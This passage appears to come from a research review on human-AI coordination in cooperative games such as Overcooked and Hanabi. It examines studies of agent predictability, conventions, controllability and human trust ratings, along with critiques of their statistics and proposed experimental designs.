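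An agent can also adapt without memory, by responding to what its partner is doing now. In the ring-shaped kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent usually adapted to the person's direction when it carried onions. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter way round even if someone was blocking it. Self-play agents tended to expect one direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people moved aside. The human-model agent's rule is more complicated but depends on things that both players can see. Someone who sees it carrying a plate knows when to step aside, and can otherwise choose their own route.

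Relying on the agent to adapt to its human partner is also fairly safe in *Overcooked*, because a collision usually delays the players by only a few steps and either one can then try something else. In Karabag and colleagues' car game, nobody can correct a wrong guess in time, so even a car that adapts to each pedestrian over several encounters would need to be predictable in the first one.

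## Experiments in the card game Hanabi

The agents in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learned in Hanabi to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. The rule is consistent and works well between agents that share it, but Carroll and colleagues give it as an example of a convention that people can't guess.

Suppose that, early in a game, a person holds a red 4 and has just drawn a blue 1. An agent with this convention gives the hint "red". A copy of the agent would play the blue 1 and score a point. A person would probably think the hint was about the red card and play it, and the team would lose a life.

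In the two-door game, a single round was enough to learn which door a deterministic agent had chosen. The Hanabi rule is also deterministic, but the hint depends on a card the person can't see until they play or discard it, perhaps several turns later. They would then have to remember the hint and notice its connection to the card. One such case would also fit many other rules, such as "red" meaning "play a blue card".

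A player who knows an agent's rule for giving hints still can't reliably predict its next hint, because the hint depends on the player's own cards, which the agent can see and the player can't. A hint the player could predict with certainty would give them no new information. Hanabi players therefore need to know a partner's policy well enough to infer which cards prompted a hint, and predicting the hint itself matters less.

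### A rule-based and a learned partner

Hu and colleagues tested their other-play agent, which had trained with shuffled colours, with a small group of people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports that it averaged 15.8 points, while a strong self-play agent averaged 9.2. The same self-play agent had scored about 21 with agents from other runs of its training method. However, each person played only one game with each agent, and the test used only two shuffled decks.

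Siu and colleagues then compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709), but the study could have missed a modest difference because it had fewer than 90 games per agent and each game used a new deal.

The two agents had similar scores, but people's opinions of them differed much more. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner, partly because some people had stopped trying to cooperate with the other-play agent and so found playing with it undemanding. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

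Conflicting conventions could explain this complaint. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that agents trained with other-play tend to signal a playable card by its number. If a person instead signals a playable card by its colour, such an agent may miss the suggestion and discard the card. A few arbitrary colour rules also remain after other-play training, and Siu and colleagues say a person could understand them only after long observation.

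The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent worse than the ten novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder. Experts also bring more conventions, so the agent can violate more of their expectations. The study doesn't test either explanation directly, because it asked people whether they understood the agent's intentions but didn't ask them to predict its moves.

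### Eight agents and 241 people

A later study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. The researchers had a pool of agents play 125 games in each pairing, measured how they behaved, and then chose eight of them to play with 241 people. Three followed hand-written rules: SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which picks any legal move at random. The other five were an other-play agent, an Any-Play agent (whose training rewards diversity), and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, which had learned to read hints more literally than self-play agents do.

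Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. After each set, people answered questions about the agent on a seven-point scale. The researchers added up six of these answers to get a teamwork rating, which they report on a scale from 0 to 35. The six answers covered teamwork, how well the person and the agent understood each other, trust, predictability and expected success in a future game.

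The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the teamwork rating. Because the random agent was so unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation without it. An asterisk marks results that were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Score with people** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| **Self-play score** | 0.45 | 0.17 |
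| **Cross-play score, same training method** | – | 0.23 |
| **Cross-play score, other methods** | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| **Action entropy** | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| **Action-response entropy** | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| **Instantaneous coordination** | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| **Context independence** | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| **Discards a card known to be playable** | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| **Plays a card known to be unplayable** | 0.33 | 0.06* |
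| **Plays a card known to be playable** | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The appendix's discussion of action-response entropy gives 0.32 instead of 0.23 for the agents without RandomBot. The slope in the paper's table and the agents' individual values are consistent with 0.23.

Siu and colleagues find it surprising that an agent's scores with other agents predict its rating better than its scores with people do. For self-play, this is true only when the random agent is included. Cross-play within one training method predicts the rating slightly better than the score with people does, 0.23 against 0.20, but it covers only the five learned agents. A score from three games with one person is also much noisier than an average over many games between agents, and the noise lowers that score's correlation with any other measure.

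With the random agent excluded, cross-play scores with agents from other methods poorly predicted how well agents did with people. The other-play and Any-Play agents had the highest cross-play scores, about 16 points each, but people gave them low ratings. The off-belief agents scored between 12.5 and 14.8 in cross-play, yet they were among the best rated and earned more points with people than the other-play and Any-Play agents.

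Participants rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly this time, so the preference for SmartBot found in 2021 did not clearly reappear. This may be because the participants were less experienced. Most people in the 2021 study were experienced players, while only 93 of the 241 in this one rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or above on the seven-point scale. Novices in the 2021 study had also rated the two agents similarly.

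The *p*-values make these correlations look more certain than they are. There were 482 ratings, but each measure from the games between agents has only one value per agent. Excluding RandomBot leaves seven values per measure, three of which belong to off-belief agents. Any property that these three share will correlate with the rating, whether or not people care about it.

The study also doesn't show what makes an agent seem predictable. People rated each agent's predictability and said which of their two agents was more predictable, but the analysis combines these answers with the others. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) reports predictability ratings separately. In that study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: a person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by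 playing with the rule-based one. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average predictability ratings were 3.7 for both the person and the rule-based agent, and 2.3 for the learned agent. The learned agent's low rating may partly reflect poor play, since agents trained with only one partner tend to play badly with others. As in the other studies, people gave their impressions and did not have to predict any moves.

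### What action entropy measures

The positive correlation for action entropy could easily give the impression that people like random partners. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible moves, namely playing or discarding one of five cards, hinting one of five colours, or hinting one of five numbers. Siu and colleagues counted how often each agent made each move over many games and calculated

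*H* = − Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of all its moves that were move *a*. The result is highest, at ln 20 ≈ 3.00, if the agent makes all 20 moves equally often. RandomBot's entropy was 2.91. The others ranged from 2.56 for HolmesBot to 2.82 for the level 2 off-belief agent, which is about as varied as choosing equally often among 13 and 17 moves respectively.

This calculation ignores the situation in which the agent made each move. Let *S* stand for everything the agent has observed when it chooses its action *A*. The total then splits into two parts:

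*H*(*A*) = *H*(*A* | *S*) + *I*(*A*; *S*).

The first part of the entropy is how random the choice remains for someone who knows the policy and what the agent has observed. The second is how much the choice depends on the situation. For a deterministic policy, the first part is zero, so all the entropy comes from the second.

Suppose an agent meets 20 situations equally often and has one fixed move for each, all different. Its action entropy is 3.00, the same as for an agent that ignores the cards and picks any of the 20 moves at random. An agent that always tosses a coin between the same two moves has an entropy of only 0.69, even though it chooses at random and the first agent does not.

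RandomBot provides direct evidence against the idea that people like randomness. It had the highest action entropy and the lowest teamwork rating, and including it changes the correlation from 0.30 to −0.09. Siu and colleagues interpret action entropy as the variety of an agent's moves. They suggest that people prefer varied play in Hanabi because an agent that, for example, discarded on every turn would be a terrible partner. They add that people might prefer a repetitive partner in a factory.

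The off-belief agents had the three highest action entropies apart from RandomBot, so the correlation may also reflect something else about them, such as hints that are easier to interpret. Researchers could test whether randomness itself matters by comparing sampled actions with most probable actions in Hanabi, as suggested for CooT. They could also measure *H*(*A* | *S*) directly from the probabilities that the policy assigns to actions in each situation.

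Action-response entropy is computed from pairs of moves, the partner's and the agent's reply. RandomBot ranked last on this measure instead of first, because it lost its games so quickly that they contained few kinds of exchange. That helps explain why including it raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the next player's. The researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line to this measure and found that ratings were highest at intermediate values. They suggest that an agent that coordinates too closely from one move to the next may neglect longer plans.

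Context independence is high when a situation and a move go together regardless of what else is happening. It correlated negatively with the teamwork rating, even though a fixed meaning might seem easier to learn. Hanabi has far more situations than moves, so a good player has to give the same hint different meanings at different times. The agents other than RandomBot ranged only from 0.103 to 0.118 on this measure, and the off-belief agents again had the lowest values. The result is too weak to show that people prefer meanings that depend on context.

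### Moves that look wrong

The last three measures in the table concern moves that a human partner can easily judge. Discarding a card that both players know to be playable wastes an immediate point, and playing a card known to be unplayable loses a life. Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike such moves even if they never worked out the rest of the agent's policy.

In the fit without RandomBot, the teamwork rating falls by 9 points for each extra percentage point of turns spent on wasted discards. But none of the remaining agents did this on more than about 0.5% of turns, so one percentage point is about twice as large as any difference between them. The agents varied more in how often they played known playable cards, from about 7% to 13% of turns, and each extra percentage point was associated with a rise of about 0.6 points in the rating.

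For known unplayable cards, the positive correlation of 0.33 comes from agents that lose early. RandomBot and HolmesBot rarely made this mistake, probably because their games ended before players had learned enough about their cards. Without these two agents, the correlation became negative, and each extra percentage point in the rate of this mistake was associated with a drop of about 6.5 points.

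People could also press a button whenever they found the agent's last move questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was known to be unplayable 43% of the time. When they pressed it after a discard, the discarded card was known to be playable 13% of the time. Agents rarely made these moves, so people evidently noticed them, but the other presses must have been about something else.

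Chakraborti and colleagues would call such moves inexplicable, but they can still be part of a good plan. Siu and colleagues mention a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but turned out to be decisive. In a cooperative game, a partner may lose trust in the agent before the purpose of such a move becomes clear. Siu and colleagues propose either training agents to avoid moves that look bad or explaining the moves to people in advance. Training agents to avoid these moves could lower the best score they can reach, and none of these experiments measured by how much.

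### Stand-ins for human players

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial stand-ins for human players in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. All the players used the H-group conventions, a large collection of strategies that people combine in different ways.

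The researchers first trained a network to imitate the recorded moves. The imitation was fragile. In three-player games with copies of itself, it scored zero about 71% of the time because it kept losing all its lives. They therefore continued with reinforcement learning in self-play, while penalising the new policy for moving away from the imitation. The training minimised

(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × *D*(imitation, new policy),

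where the game loss is lower when the policy plays better, *D* measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the imitation's, and λ sets the balance between them. The share of three-player games with a score of zero fell to about 0.3%.

The two-player stand-ins matched a person's next move 63% of the time in games they had not trained on. The person's move was among the stand-ins' two most probable choices 82% of the time and among their top four 95% of the time. The plain imitations had matched people's moves more often, by 3 percentage points for one stand-in and 8 for the other, so improving the stand-ins' play made their moves somewhat less like people's. The stand-ins gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

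The next table shows how other agents scored with the stand-ins. The agents that used human data had only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from. The prediction loss measures how poorly an agent predicted people's moves in two-player games, so lower is better.

| Agent | Two players, average | Two players, median | Prediction loss | Three players, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
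| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – |
| **Trained with an imitation of people** | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| **Other-play** | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| **Imitation plus reinforcement learning** | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| **Self-play** | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions** | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 |
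| **Imitation alone** | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| **Stand-ins with each other** | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning came closest to the stand-ins' own score without using any human games. The other-play agent's median score was about 5 points above its average, which suggests it usually did quite well but sometimes lost all its lives and scored zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and its results are weak evidence about newer models. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 without a description of the conventions and nearly twice that with one. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference.

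In Siu and colleagues' 2025 study, the off-belief agents also scored higher with people than the other-play agent did. This is some evidence that the stand-ins can rank training methods correctly, especially since many participants were beginners who would not have known the H-group conventions.

The prediction loss is harder to interpret. A low loss means that an agent predicts human moves well. If the agent also chooses such moves, a person might anticipate it by considering what they would do in its place. But the agent that only imitated people scored 2.12, despite having the lowest loss of the agents limited to the smaller set of games. An agent can predict most human moves well and still score poorly if occasional mistakes end the game.

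The loss also penalises policies that are nearly deterministic. Suppose an agent is nearly certain of every prediction and is right four times in five, but gives the person's actual move a one-in-a-billion chance the other time. Its average loss is about 4.1, which is worse than the 3.0 it would get by guessing evenly among all 20 moves. The large losses for self-play and for the agent trained with an imitation of people may therefore reflect overconfidence more than unusual play.

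The test measures how well an agent predicts people, which may be quite different from how well people predict the agent. The score with a stand-in shows whether the stand-in's replies suit the agent, but a stand-in might reply well without having expected the agent's move. It can take into account earlier moves in a game, including moves that don't fit its conventions. But its network doesn't change between games, so it can't learn that an agent's red hint refers to the newest card, as a person might after several evenings of play.

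The stand-ins learned only from games between people, as did the imitation of people in the off-belief tests, so they have the same limits. Siu and colleagues say such agents probably don't capture how people respond when they lose trust in a partner. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tests which individual conventions remain when a network imitates human play, because a similar average score could hide differences in conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues themselves say the stand-ins still need to be validated in games with people.

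The same networks could give a more direct estimate of predictability. Researchers could give a stand-in the agent's view of the game, including the cards the agent can see, and record the probability it assigns to the agent's actual move. A low average would mean that the agent often makes moves an H-group player would not make in its place. This estimate would not show whether people learn to predict the agent, so people would also have to make the same predictions, once when they first play with the agent and again after many games.

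## What people say they want from an AI partner

Surveys and interviews often ask people what they would want from an AI teammate before they have worked with one. Respondents can say that a partner should be predictable without giving up any of their score for it. Their answers are good evidence of what they think about, but weaker evidence of what they would choose.

### Surveys and interviews

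McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, cite a survey for the claim that AI teammates must be predictable, particularly if they act with a lot of autonomy. For that survey, reported in *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2023) gave 103 people ten short scenarios about an AI teammate's level of autonomy in incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. Their main result is that the right level of autonomy depends on how formal and predictable the team's tasks are, so it concerns the predictability of the work rather than of the AI. They also conclude that a good AI teammate has to adapt as a person would, which could make it harder to predict.

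*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites Zhang, McNeese, Freeman and colleagues (2021) among its sources for the claim that people prefer predictable and transparent agents. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues list four expectations: skill at the task, shared understanding, communication and human-like behaviour. Shared understanding may require some predictability, but the two are not the same. Expectations also vary with the work. Panchanadikar and Freeman interviewed 15 independent game developers, who wanted AI to complement human creative work rather than imitate it.

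Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Perceived System Predictability*. They asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Another 20 described what it means to feel able to predict an AI. Some of them didn't want AI to be too predictable. One, who had racing games and chatbots in mind, wanted it to be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way". That may be sensible for a game opponent, but the same person might not want unpredictability from a self-driving car at a crossing.

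### A rating, a forecast and a score

Studies of AI partners use three measures that are easy to confuse: how predictable people rate an agent, how well they forecast its next move, and how well the team scores.

Suppose a person and an AI agent play a cooking game in which they earn a point each round if they fill a pot and serve a soup. One agent always serves, but drops half the soups. The person can predict its job every time, yet the team averages only 5 points in ten rounds. A second agent does whichever job the person leaves, and chooses at random between two equally short routes to it. The person can predict its route only half the time, but the team earns all 10 points. The person may well say afterwards that the second agent was more predictable, because nothing went wrong with it.

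Luck can also make a person's rating of an agent's predictability differ from how well they can forecast its actions. In the two-door game, one person in 32 will match a coin-tossing agent in each of the first five rounds. They would probably call it very predictable, but their chance of matching it in the sixth round is still one half.

Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire for rating predictability. People state how far they agree with six sentences, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", and the average is the score. Two of the sentences are about whether the person has seen enough of the system, and two are about whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern and reasons they can identify. The first pair corresponds to agents that are hard to predict because the partner has seen too little of them, and the second to agents that are hard to predict because they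 act at random. But in a test with 200 people, answers to the two pairs had a correlation of 0.88, so people hardly separated the two reasons. A deterministic agent with an unfamiliar rule may therefore get the same rating as a random one, although more practice would help only with the deterministic agent.

In a second study, also with 200 people, Schuff and colleagues compared the questionnaire rating with how well participants could predict a program's decisions. The simple program added up word scores to decide whether a restaurant review was positive. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. Six groups of 25 differed in what explanations they saw and whether they could try out their own sentences. Two more groups saw versions with random noise in the word scores.

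Explanations changed the rating but not how well people predicted the program. Noise made their predictions worse without lowering the rating. The rating still helped to identify who would predict the program well, whereas people who trusted the program more tended to predict it worse.

The result for noise is less surprising than it sounds because only two of the example sentences appeared more than once, which gave participants little chance to see the program contradict itself. Groups of 25 were also small enough that a moderate difference in ratings could easily go undetected. Unlike a partner, the program didn't react to participants.

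Forecasting tests are rarer in research on partners, but they are practical. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), people saw the first part of a robot's sequence of targets and predicted the rest. The researchers recorded whether each prediction was entirely correct and, if not, how many changes it needed. They also asked which robots were best and worst, so they could compare opinions with forecasts. Their model's estimates of how predictable each sequence was correlated with people's accuracy at 0.87.

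### Control over the partner

An agent is more predictable to someone who chooses what it will do, so a person who asks for a predictable partner may want to be in charge of it. Nols, Ulfert and Gevers treat predictability and directability as separate conditions for teams of people and autonomous agents, and McDonald and Gonzalez's experiments in *Overcooked* come close to separating them.

The agent trained with extra rewards or penalties for three actions: delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot and putting soup in a dish. The size of each reward or penalty changed at random between training games, and the agent could see the current values. After training, a person could change the agent's behaviour by changing these values. The first experiment had 59 participants and used neutral settings that nobody could see. Teams served significantly more soups with this agent than with a self-play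 agent in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. With the controllable version, they could set each of two behaviours, "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot", to encouraged, discouraged or neutral. The fixed version displayed random settings that they couldn't change, and the hidden version didn't display its random settings. In each of two kitchens, people played three rounds with every version and then chose a partner for a tenth round. After each round they rated, on a 21-step scale, whether their partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with.

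The table gives the differences in ratings at equal team scores. An asterisk marks differences that were not significant.

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, compared with hidden** | +1.76 | +0.39* | +0.18* |
| **Controllable, compared with hidden** | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| **Controllable, compared with fixed** | +0.01* | +0.94 | +0.83 |

Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable. Being able to choose the settings made it more enjoyable without making it seem more predictable. The last row also adjusts for how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings, which could hide a difference in predictability because the two ratings are closely related. But in the first two rows, which don't have this adjustment, the controllable version leads in predictability by only 0.33. These results are the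 best evidence that liking control is distinct from liking predictability.

People may still have liked getting the behaviour they wanted, regardless of who chose it. The analysis controls for the settings and the kitchen, but not for whether the settings suited each person.

The same analysis suggests that predictability ratings partly reflect success. The rating rose by 0.90 points with each additional soup, so two more soups raised it about as much as displaying the settings did. Teams may serve more soups because the person can anticipate the agent, or people may call an agent predictable because the game went well.

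Because the comparison holds the score constant, it can't show whether control improved performance. People's choices in the last round suggest that it sometimes didn't. In three kitchens they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better and they earned a bonus for every soup. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability, since an agent with one job is easier to anticipate. But such an agent also leaves the other job to the person, and after three rounds people may not have known which settings scored best.

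### Considerate partners

Mayer and colleagues tested agents that differed mainly in how much they took the person into account. In their game, targets worth different numbers of points cross a circular field, and each player clicks on a target to intercept it. A marker shows which target each player is pursuing. The 287 participants each played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, once with at most 5 targets on the field and once with at most 15, and each time chose the agent they preferred.

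| Agent | Strategy | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant** | Plans the best sequence of up to three targets and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| **Omit** | Does the same but leaves the targets the person is about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| **Divide** | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| **Delay** | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
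| **Bottom-Feeder** | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent and almost as high with Omit. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance. Omit was far more popular, and choosing it lowered the team's score little, if at all. The Ignorant agent itself earned more than any other agent, while its partners did worst.

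People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Neither their own score nor the agent's explained which agent they preferred. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person had already marked. A model with these objective measures predicted 62% of the choices. A model that used people's answers to eight rating questions predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many, but agreeing with a statement such as "The bot and I were a team" is already close to stating a preference.

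One of the eight statements was "I understood the bot's intentions", and the average answer did not differ between agents. The large difference in popularity between Omit and the Ignorant agent therefore can't come from one seeming easier to understand. With many targets, however, there was moderate evidence that people preferred the agent whose intentions they felt they understood better.

The answers may have been so similar because the markers showed everyone where every agent was going. The statement also doesn't cover a kind of prediction that is useful in this game. A person who clicks on a target can count on Omit to leave it alone, even if they have no idea which other target it will choose. Considerate behaviour can make an agent predictable in the one respect its partner cares about, so this experiment can't fully separate considerateness from predictability.

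In pilot tests, people found the agents erratic if they changed plans for a small gain and rigid if they rarely changed plans. The final versions switched only when a new plan was at least 20% better.

### Competence and predictable mistakes

People may also like predictable agents because those agents do the job well. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), people preferred a steady robot to one that kept adapting, and the researchers suspect the adaptive robot was too unpredictable. But the steady robot also came near the open edge of the table less often, so it was easier to keep from falling off.

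In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) varied agents' competence and predictability separately. Thirty people defended cities from missiles in a video game. Each person fired while an agent aimed, and could take over the aiming at any time. Two of the agents tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right, while two others missed in random directions. In each pair, one agent was accurate and the other wasn't. In simulations without people, agents with the same level of accuracy performed about equally well.

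| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the person aimed, per 90-second round | Trust, from 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate, consistent misses** | 82% | 5 seconds | 7.8 |
| **Accurate, random misses** | 72% | 11 seconds | 6.3 |
| **Inaccurate, consistent misses** | 60% | 24 seconds | 2.2 |
| **Inaccurate, random misses** | 58% | 28 seconds | 2.2 |

Consistent misses raised trust only when the agent was accurate. People evidently didn't value predictability enough to trust an inaccurate agent whose misses were consistent, and with either inaccurate agent they destroyed fewer missiles than the 64% they destroyed alone. Even with the accurate agents, people may have trusted the consistent one more because the team destroyed more missiles with it. Participants didn't rate the agents' predictability or forecast where the next shot would go, so we can't tell whether they noticed the direction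 of the misses or just found one agent easier to correct.

### Measuring all three

A study could collect all three measurements in *Overcooked* with an agent like McDonald and Gonzalez's. Researchers would pause the game at random moments and ask the person which job the agent would do next and which way it would step. Some questions should be conditional, such as whether the agent would pick up an onion if the person left one on the counter. Researchers would need to compare the answers with the best possible forecast. If an agent takes its most likely action 70% of the time, someone who predicts it correctly 68% of the time has learned to predict it nearly as well as possible.

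Participants would rate the agent's predictability before seeing the team's score, so that the score had less influence on the rating. The score would come from rounds without pauses. Half the participants would never get forecasting questions, in case the questions made people watch the agent more closely. Predictability should also be rated separately from trust or enjoyment, because a combined rating would hide any difference between them.

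An experiment could separate the effect of control from that of predictability by first asking all participants which settings they want. One group would get those settings because they chose them, a second would get the settings they wanted apparently by chance, and a third would get different ones. All three groups would see the settings on the screen. If the first two groups liked their partner equally well, that would suggest that people care about what the agent does and not about having decided it. A version of the agent that never took an onion or dish the person was reaching for could similarly test the effect of considerate behaviour, as long as its other moves were no easier to predict.
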